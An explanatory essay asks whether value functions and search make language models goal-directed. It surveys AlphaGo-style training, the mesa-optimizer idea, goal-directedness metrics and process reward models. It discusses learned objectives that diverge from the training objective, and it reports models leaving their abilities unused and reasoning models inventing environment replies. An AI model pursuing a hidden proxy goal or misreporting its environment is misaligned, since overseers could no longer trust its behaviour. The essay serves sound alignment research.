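# Do learned value functions and search make language models more goal-directed?

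## Language models, rewards, values and search: the basics

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Engineers can combine it with a value function and a search procedure, two components that first succeeded in game-playing programs. The value function is a learned estimate of how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out. The search procedure generates several continuations and uses these estimates to choose among them. Programs with both components have beaten the strongest human professionals at Go and the strongest earlier programs at chess, and researchers have since added both to language models.

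People naturally describe a chess program of this kind as trying to win. It is less clear whether giving a language model the same parts makes it pursue a goal. AI safety researchers care about the answer because a system that pursues a goal may do so in ways its designers neither foresaw nor wanted.

### A language model as a policy

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training these models, the probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training on existing text adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that product larger. In practice, training minimizes the sum of −log P(token | all earlier tokens). A token adds more to this sum when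 the model gave it a lower probability, so a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Lambert introduces its vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action given the temperature. It starts out random, and trial and error shifts it towards actions that bring more reward.

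For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably for this reason. The state changes more simply than in the thermostat's room, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. But when the model calls a tool or a user replies, the outside world supplies part of the next state.

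How much text counts as one action is a matter of convention. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses single tokens for some tasks and whole sentences for others. A program can list every possible token, but a long answer then takes very many steps. Using sentences reduces the number of steps, but there are far too many possible sentences to list, so the program has to sample a handful. Lambert describes a coarser convention, usual in training from human feedback, that treats the entire response as one action with one reward. All of these conventions fit the same formal model, so the number of "decisions" in an answer depends on which one is used.

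### Imitation and reinforcement

A policy can learn by copying examples or by trying things and seeing how they turn out. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that in 2015 became the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go, did both in turn. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between people. It came to predict the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. They then had the network play earlier versions of itself and went on adjusting it according to who won. Side by side, the two learning rules look nearly the same:

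- Imitation: change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(the human's move | position)
- Reinforcement: change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(the network's own move | position)

The gradient is the direction to shift the weights to make the move more probable. The factor z is +1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost. Training therefore makes every move in a won game more likely, including blunders, and every move in a lost game less likely. It takes many games for good moves to be reinforced more than bad ones. The stated purpose was "winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The reinforced network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate.

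A model can be better at prediction but worse at the task. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

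Lambert draws the same contrast for language models. Fine-tuning on example answers corrects the model token by token, while reinforcement learning scores a complete response and can also push the model away from bad ones. In the textbook's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had neither kind of fine-tuning, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B answered in two sentences and stopped, but it was trained on example answers as well as with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

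Two features of current practice blur the line further. Reinforcement of a language model starts from a network that already predicts text well, and trainers usually penalize it for moving away from that starting point. They maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of drifting. With a large β the result stays close to the original predictor. Some work drops the penalty altogether, as *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) does by setting β to zero.

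Developers also alternate the two kinds of learning. According to Lambert, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 began with more than 100,000 examples of worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off. Next they fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, many of them selected from the reinforced model's own output, and finished with more reinforcement learning. "It only predicts the next token" is therefore a poor summary of how such a model is trained, though it correctly describes the form of the model's output.

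### Return, rollout and value

A rollout is one complete run sampled from the policy. For a language model, it is typically a prompt and one full completion. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. In many settings, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor below 1 for every step that precedes it, so later rewards count for less, but training on language usually omits the discount. The reward also tends to come all at once. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, for instance, the reward is 0 for every token except the last, where it is a number between 0 and 1 for success at the task.

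The value of a state is the return to expect from there on if a given policy carries on:

V(s) = E[ sum of the rewards still to come | current state s, policy π ]

Suppose a model tries to solve a mathematics problem in three steps. It picks a method, does the calculation and writes the final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model picks algebra with probability 0.25 and trial and error with probability 0.75. Its calculation is correct with probability 0.75 if it picked algebra and 0.25 if it picked trial and error. It then writes the correct answer with probability 0.8 after a correct calculation and never after a wrong one. We can calculate the values by working backwards from the final answer.

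| State | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation done, and right | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Algebra chosen | 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trial and error chosen | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Problem read, nothing written | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model here is three times as likely to choose the method whose value is a third of the other's. A text's probability under the policy is different from its value, and a text predictor gives only the probability. Value also depends on the policy that continues the text. If further training removed every slip in the last step, the value of the problem with no solution steps written would rise from 0.3 to 0.375, even though its wording stayed the same.

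Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, so the value has to be estimated. One way is to run many rollouts from the state and average their returns. A hundred rollouts after the choice of algebra should give about sixty successes. Another way is to train a network to predict the return, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual return. A single evaluation by AlphaGo's value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the policy trained by reinforcement learning, using 15,000 times less computation.

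A value network can score well on its training data and still predict poorly on new positions. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorized outcomes. When they instead trained it on thirty million positions, each from a separate game, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

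Reinforcement learning can also work without a value network. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* uses a method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average is a rollout estimate of the question's value, but the method doesn't produce a function that could score a half-finished answer. A language model trained heavily with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily come with a value function.

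### What search adds to a policy

In the three-step example, a program that looked up the values of both methods and always took the better one would double the success rate, from 0.3 to 0.6, without changing the model's weights. A policy by itself takes whatever action it samples, while search compares alternatives first. In Go, a program can't try every alternative, because each position has around 250 legal moves and a game lasts around 150 moves. AlphaGo used a policy network to propose a few plausible moves and a value network to judge the resulting positions, so it did not have to play every sequence to the end of the game. A tree search compared the sequences and chose a move. On one machine, this combination won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

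In that project, the search worked better with proposals from the imitating network than with those from the stronger, reinforced one. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement concentrates on the single best.

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) used no human games and began from random play. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value, and it learned from the moves that the search selected. Silver and colleagues measured what search contributed during play on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Search also contributed to the lower rating, because the network was trained throughout to match search results.

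AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

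Unlike a game, a conversation has no exact rules or undisputed result. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) still considered the design of a good value function for general conversation an open question.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether values and search make a language model goal-directed runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

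1. Does the whole system behave as if it had a goal? Observers can study this from outside, by watching what the system does as circumstances change, and researchers have proposed formal measures for it.
2. Does the system run an optimization procedure by construction? To find out, one reads the code that surrounds the model.
3. Has the language model itself learned to optimize, so that its own computation compares options against some objective? Neither good results nor the surrounding code can settle this.

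Work by Schultz and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on text records of board games. The text included the chess engine Stockfish's estimates of how likely each move was to win. They then had the model play chess in three set-ups: alone, inside a tree search they had programmed, and after extra training to write out its own search tree before naming a move.

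| Set-up | Behaves as if it wanted to win? | Optimizer by construction? | Has the network learned to search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Yes, at about 2,923 Elo | Barely: software takes the top-scored move, with no look-ahead | Its play does not tell |
| Network inside a programmed tree search | Yes, at about 3,209 Elo with 2,000 simulations per move | Yes | Its play does not tell; the weights are the same as above |
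| Network trained to write out search trees | Mostly | No outside search | Yes, at least in the text it writes |

The ratings are estimates from games against Stockfish at various strengths. The second set-up adds search, which is a genuine optimizer, and its rating is nearly 300 points higher than the first's. The network is the same in both, so anything it learned about searching was learned before the search was added.

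In the third set-up, the model writes out the search in its own output. The network produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one position it first favoured a weaker move, then switched to the only winning move after writing out the lines one step further. It learned to search by imitating search trees that the researchers had prepared, without any reinforcement for winning. It was also less single-minded than the word "search" suggests, since it sometimes moved its pieces about aimlessly in positions it had already won. Its search training had included no examples of quick wins, and Schultz and colleagues stopped these games once either side had a decisive advantage to avoid this aimless play.

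## What it means to call a system goal-directed, and how it is measured

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as future work, though it observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Some current definitions depend on the algorithm a system runs, and others on how well a goal explains its behaviour.

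### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a definition based on internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible tools for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself generally doesn't optimize anything.

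By this definition, a language model inside a programmed tree search is part of an optimizer, but the model itself may not be an optimizer.

A network might also learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues called the training process the base optimizer and a trained model that itself optimizes a mesa-optimizer. The second term refers to a network that runs an optimization algorithm, and does not imply a small agent inside it. One of their examples of an optimizer is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system whose designers built a tree search into its value calculation. A sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn a similar calculation through training. Hubinger and colleagues considered the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers very poorly understood.

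A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose a system learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and training rewards it for reaching a door. The system might search for ways to reach a door or for ways to reach something red, and it would earn full reward during training with either objective. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system with the second objective would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

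An observer could also infer an objective from a system's behaviour alone, and Hubinger and colleagues called this the behavioral objective. Arguably everything has one. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes a score of 1 for behaving like a bottle cap and 0 for anything else, but this description isn't useful. They expected mesa-optimizers to have more meaningful behavioral objectives, because a search selects their outputs by a consistent standard. They acknowledged in a footnote that this was an assumption, and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. The structural definition of an optimizer is clear, but its link to the behaviour that worries safety researchers is a conjecture.

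### Selecting and steering

Demski (2019) replied in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In selection, a process can try any candidate from a set, finds out how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. Only the final choice matters. In control, a process gets one path through the world, and each action it takes changes which actions are possible later.

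A thermostat is a simple controller that compares the temperature with a target and turns the heater on or off, without comparing alternatives. A heat-seeking missile may have a simple model of the world that tracks its target, but it probably calculates its course from formulas. If so, it has no goal under the structural definition, even though it represents a target and steers towards it. A chess program is also a controller, since it plays one game and cannot take moves back, but it contains a selection process because it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones. Demski called this design the best known way to build a powerful controller, but thought systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage.

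A system can steer well without search. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a hot tub that needs to be heated from 60°F to 102°F. No heating schedule found by search would beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. Someone who understands the problem well enough can build the right response into the controller.

Language models can be used for both selection and control. If a program has a model write sixteen answers and shows the user only the one with the best score, the other fifteen have no effect, so this is selection. An agent that sends emails or deletes files exercises control, even if it chooses each step by search. Its search can only find what looks best according to its own model of the world, but its success depends on what actually happens. For the same reason, a system guided by a value function can choose an action that has a high estimated value but turns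 out badly.

In the discussion below the essay, a co-author of the learned-optimization paper explained its focus on selection. Given an unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick something that scores high on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and said that a purely behavioural definition would be better, because behaviour causes the harm, but that they had not found one. Demski added that a safeguard against learned search might miss controllers like the missile, which use little computation for search.

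### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. MEG is the improvement in predicting a system's decisions that comes from assuming it pursues that utility, compared with guessing at random:

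MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

- π is the policy under study, and U is the utility function that it may be pursuing.
- D stands for each decision in turn, Pa_D for the information on which the decision depends, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. A random guess gives each option a probability of 1/|dom(D)|.
- Π_U is a set of model policies that pursue U with different degrees of success. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, the set contains the most random policy that reaches it, which is the one with maximum entropy.
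- π* is one of these model policies. The term log π*(D | Pa_D) is higher when π* gave a higher probability to the decision that the system made.
- E_π is the average over the decisions that π makes, and "max" means taking the π* that predicts them best.

Using the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its utility function and its competence. For a single decision, π* chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best option. A negative β favours worse options. For a sequence of decisions, a kind of value function replaces the expected utility, so that the model policies take later steps into account.

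In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's decisions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

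The same calculation works for the earlier three-step mathematics problem, in which the model chose the better method only a quarter of the time. If the choice of method is the only decision and a correct answer is the utility, the model's MEG is 0.13. A program that uses the same model but looks up the values of both methods and always takes the better one scores 0.69. On this measure, adding accurate value estimates and a simple search makes the whole system more goal-directed.

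However, the model's score of 0.13 is misleading because the model prefers the worse method. MEG gives the same score to a policy that reliably fails as to one that reliably succeeds, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, which would give −0.13 here.

MEG also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world with progressively larger target areas. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the target grew, although every policy was optimal, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of goal-directedness. The researchers also measured MEG with respect to whichever utility function best predicted the behaviour. That score stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest target squares, and so seemed strongly directed at those squares.

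Applying MEG to a language model requires a careful choice of outcomes. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues thought that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. One would have to use some effect of the text, such as whether a program works, and be able to try other policies in the same environment. The score can also depend on the situations a policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

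Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a definition that would be easier to compute. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones. A sparse reward function gives reward in only a few states, so doing well on it should require looking ahead. They compare policies from different sources. One source picks actions at random, and another picks a sparse reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

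G(π) = P(π | sparse-reward source) / P(π | random source)

Calculating these probabilities directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which source a policy came from. If both sources supply equally many policies and the classifier assigns probability p to the sparse-reward source, then G = p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. They tried a version with dense rewards in randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that scored higher did this less often and could reach more states.

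Their test on language models was much further from the definition. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token and others on a single random token, then trained a classifier that used the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds. On models trained with a second dataset, it correctly placed copies corrected on ten tokens between the two. But predicting one random token is still imitation. The classifier detected how many tokens the training had corrected, and the experiment does not show that this is related to pursuing a goal.

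### Using the capabilities a system has

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

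GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capabilities − random return)

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model can measure blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17.4 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if a more capable model would have done better.

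Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by breaking larger tasks into parts and testing each part by itself. The tasks used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Height measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, but the model could take any number of them.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
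|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Use all the blocks, with known heights, to plan two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Plan the two towers and build them, despite random errors and distracting text | The three planning abilities, plus building a requested arrangement |
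| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All five abilities |

For information gathering, they recorded the errors that a model made when it only had to estimate a height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used ten thousand simulations to calculate the return the model would get if it fully used its capabilities.

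Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built a poor pair of towers.

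Goal-directedness (GD) scores distinguished the models differently than task success did. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its GD score was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes at that task, but about as often as its results on the separate parts of the task predicted, so its GD score was high. The models' GD rankings were roughly the same on all four tasks.

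Everitt and colleagues checked two other explanations for the low scores. Long conversations can make models perform worse, so they had the Gemini models do all the parts in sequence in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. They also tested the effect of encouragement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but most of the gap remained even with encouragement.

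A low score may reflect a competing goal. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those aims effectively. The calculation also assumes the model can put the parts together, and on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

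Everitt and colleagues found that early-2025 models without extended reasoning often left abilities unused. They also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies. Reward has played the largest part in training reasoning models, so the study leaves open whether training on reward leads models to use more of their abilities.

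### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework an observer has chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples concern situations in which behaviour makes no difference. A mouse may look for cheese in a grid that has none, a stone may replace the mouse, or a black hole may replace the cheese and swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG sensibly gives a score of 0 in these cases, because the most random policy is the random guess when no decision affects the utility. As Rajcic and Søgaard note, 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They suggest that the capability-conditioned measure might work better,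 but its formula is undefined here because the best return equals the random return, which means dividing zero by zero.

Their point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or even anything yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, MEG gives the same score to "reach cheese" and "reach something yellow". The maze with red doors raises the same problem. Testing the mouse with yellow objects that are not cheese would tell these two goals apart, but there would always be other goals it could not distinguish.

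*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, because the observer has to state the candidate objectives. This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, since two people who agree on the decisions, outcomes and utility functions will calculate the same MEG. The observer uses judgement in choosing which of these to include. But *The Veto Variable* accepts that a high score shows only that some objective predicts the behaviour well, not that the system has that objective.

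The other behavioural measures involve similar choices. Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and define the return themselves, which leaves less doubt about what they are measuring. They must still choose how to divide a task into parts, and they acknowledge that a different division might reveal other unused abilities. In Xu and Rivera's method, the score depends on which reward functions the researcher samples, and whether a reward counts as sparse depends on how the researcher divides the environment into states.

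Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to work out their strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goal-directedness in language-model agents that interact with people and each other, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure.

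The objection applies less to the structural definition, since whether a program runs a search does not depend on the observer. But a search or a goal is hard to recognize inside a trained network. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take many forms in a network's weights. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. However, the weights probably did contain this information, since running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's design may explain the failure.

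Demski had already conceded part of the objection for control. Measuring how strongly a controller steers requires someone to decide what else it could have done, because the controller does not supply a list of alternatives. Demski also considered that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. For example, a chess program looks like a controller to its opponent and like a selector to someone reading its code.

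### One agent, several verdicts

A study of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, shows how much conclusions about one agent's goal-directedness can differ. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model move one step at a time towards a goal square in grids with walls, with the whole grid provided as text. The model is a controller in Demski's sense, regardless of what it computes internally, because it follows one path and cannot undo its steps.

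On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were the best available, and on 15 by 15 grids 78.7% were. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. A utility function that rewards reaching the goal would therefore predict the model's moves far better than chance, and MEG should be well above zero. But when Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. A utility function that also gave some weight to keys might predict those runs better than one that rewards only reaching the goal.

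The model's accuracy may fall on larger grids because it represents the grid poorly. A measure of goal-directedness that accounts for capabilities could therefore give a different result from one based on performance alone, which would treat the fall as weaker goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructions were blurred but usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

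That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Across all moves, the real grid accounted for about 87% of the model's choices, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. The reconstruction did better with several possible positions allowed for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

These results don't establish whether the model is a mesa-optimizer. Another probe predicted the model's next move from its activations 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and sometimes predicted several moves in a row, so the activations carry some information about a route. But a model could have that information without having compared the route with others, and under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must compare options against an objective inside the model. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations their probes had read, one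 layer at a time, the model's choice of moves did not change.

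## How a learned evaluator scores unfinished text

The grid-walking model that Arghal and colleagues studied may compare routes against an objective, but any such comparison happens in its activations, where it is hard to find. Adding an evaluator to a language model makes part of such a comparison visible, because the evaluator gives each unfinished text a score. Depending on how engineers trained the evaluator, the score may estimate whether the text is correct so far or whether it will lead to success. Developers often use the same name for both kinds of evaluator.

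### Scoring finished answers

An outcome reward model scores a complete answer. During training, software can often check an answer directly. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, for example, matched the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one. A new problem comes without a known answer, so the outcome reward model has to predict what the check would find. Engineers sample many answers, label each one y = 1 if it passes and y = 0 if it fails, and minimize the cross-entropy loss

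L = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

where r is the predicted probability of passing. As in next-token training, the loss is larger when the model gave the actual result a lower probability.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for such comparisons, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ the score of the other, and σ the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The scores can therefore rank answers, but they are not probabilities of success.

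An outcome reward model can also score a partial answer, although it was trained only on complete ones. In case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), such a model's scores fluctuated from step to step and bore little relation to where the mistake was. Larger models seem to do better. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters located wrong steps better than several smaller models built for that task.

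### Three ways to label a step

A process reward model gives a score after every step, so its training data needs a label for each one. Human annotators can supply the labels by reading each solution and marking the first error. They usually stop there because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it is unclear what would make a later step "correct". Labeling by hand is slow, and PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of this kind, needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems.

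A cheaper method is to have a language model continue from each step several times and count the successes. Suppose a model samples 8 continuations of a half-finished proof, and a proof checker accepts 5 of the finished proofs. The label for the half-finished proof is then 5/8 = 0.625. Engineers can replace y with this number in the cross-entropy loss, which is then lowest at r = 0.625. They can also use a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried both kinds of label, with 8 continuations per step, on solutions to about 500,000 problems.

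A label based on eight continuations is noisy. If the true chance of success were 0.625, the model would get exactly 5 successes only 28% of the time, and the standard error of the label would be 0.17. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) therefore trains an evaluator on the count of successes rather than the ratio. The evaluator outputs an estimated chance of success and a measure of how reliable that estimate is, and the loss is −log P(K successes in N continuations) given both. Using both outputs to pick the best of 16 answers gave an average accuracy 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than using a standard process reward model.

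Labels can also come from another language model that reads the solution and judges each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the model the correct final answer produced slightly worse training data than the vote did, because the model then tended to mark flawed steps as correct in solutions that ended correctly.

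Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the three sources by training a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on each. They measured how often the answer each evaluator picked from eight was correct, and how well each evaluator found the first wrong step in a solution. The second measure, an F1 score, combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of 8 | Finding the first error (F1) |
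|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgments | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking of the three evaluators reverses between the two tests. Their accuracy differs little, and none of them beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which gave 66.2%. They differ widely at finding errors, where the evaluator trained on people's labels did best with less than a third of the data.

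### Learning values from complete runs

Training a value network by squared error, as AlphaGo's designers did, doesn't require fresh continuations from every step. Engineers can take a single complete run and use its final reward, z, as the target for every state along the way:

L = Σ_t ( v(s_t) − z )²

Here v(s_t) is the network's estimate after step t. A single result is a very noisy target, since the half-finished proof gets either 0 or 1. But squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average result, which is the probability of success when rewards are 0 and 1. A well-trained value function should therefore also give the half-finished proof about 0.625. *TPPO* (2026) uses this equivalence to check a value network against sampled continuations.

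The alternative is temporal-difference learning, in which the target is the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state:

L = Σ_t ( v(s_t) − [ r_t + v(s_{t+1}) ] )²

Training treats the part in square brackets as fixed, and after the last step it is just the final reward. Suppose the network scores the half-finished proof 0.5, then 0.8 after one more step, but the run ends in failure. The first loss uses a target of 0, so training lowers the estimate of 0.5, while the second uses a target of 0.8, so training raises it. Under the second loss, the failure directly lowers only the estimate for the last state, and lowering the earlier estimates takes further runs. A common compromise, TD-λ, blends the two targets, with λ = 1 giving the final result and λ = 0 giving the one-step target.

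*ReST-RL* (2025) proves that averaging the learned values of next states gives a less variable estimate than generating each continuation to the end. The proof assumes that the value model has no systematic error. A network early in training has such errors, and temporal-difference learning spreads them from one state to another.

To build the evaluator in their 2023 system TS-LLM, Feng and colleagues started from the language model's own transformer and added a small network that outputs a single number at every token. The number at the last token of a step is the value of the text so far, and the number at the last token of a finished answer is the predicted final reward, so one network serves as both value function and outcome reward model. To train it, they sampled answers from the policy, obtained the true reward for each and minimized the squared error, with targets from either final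 results or TD-λ.

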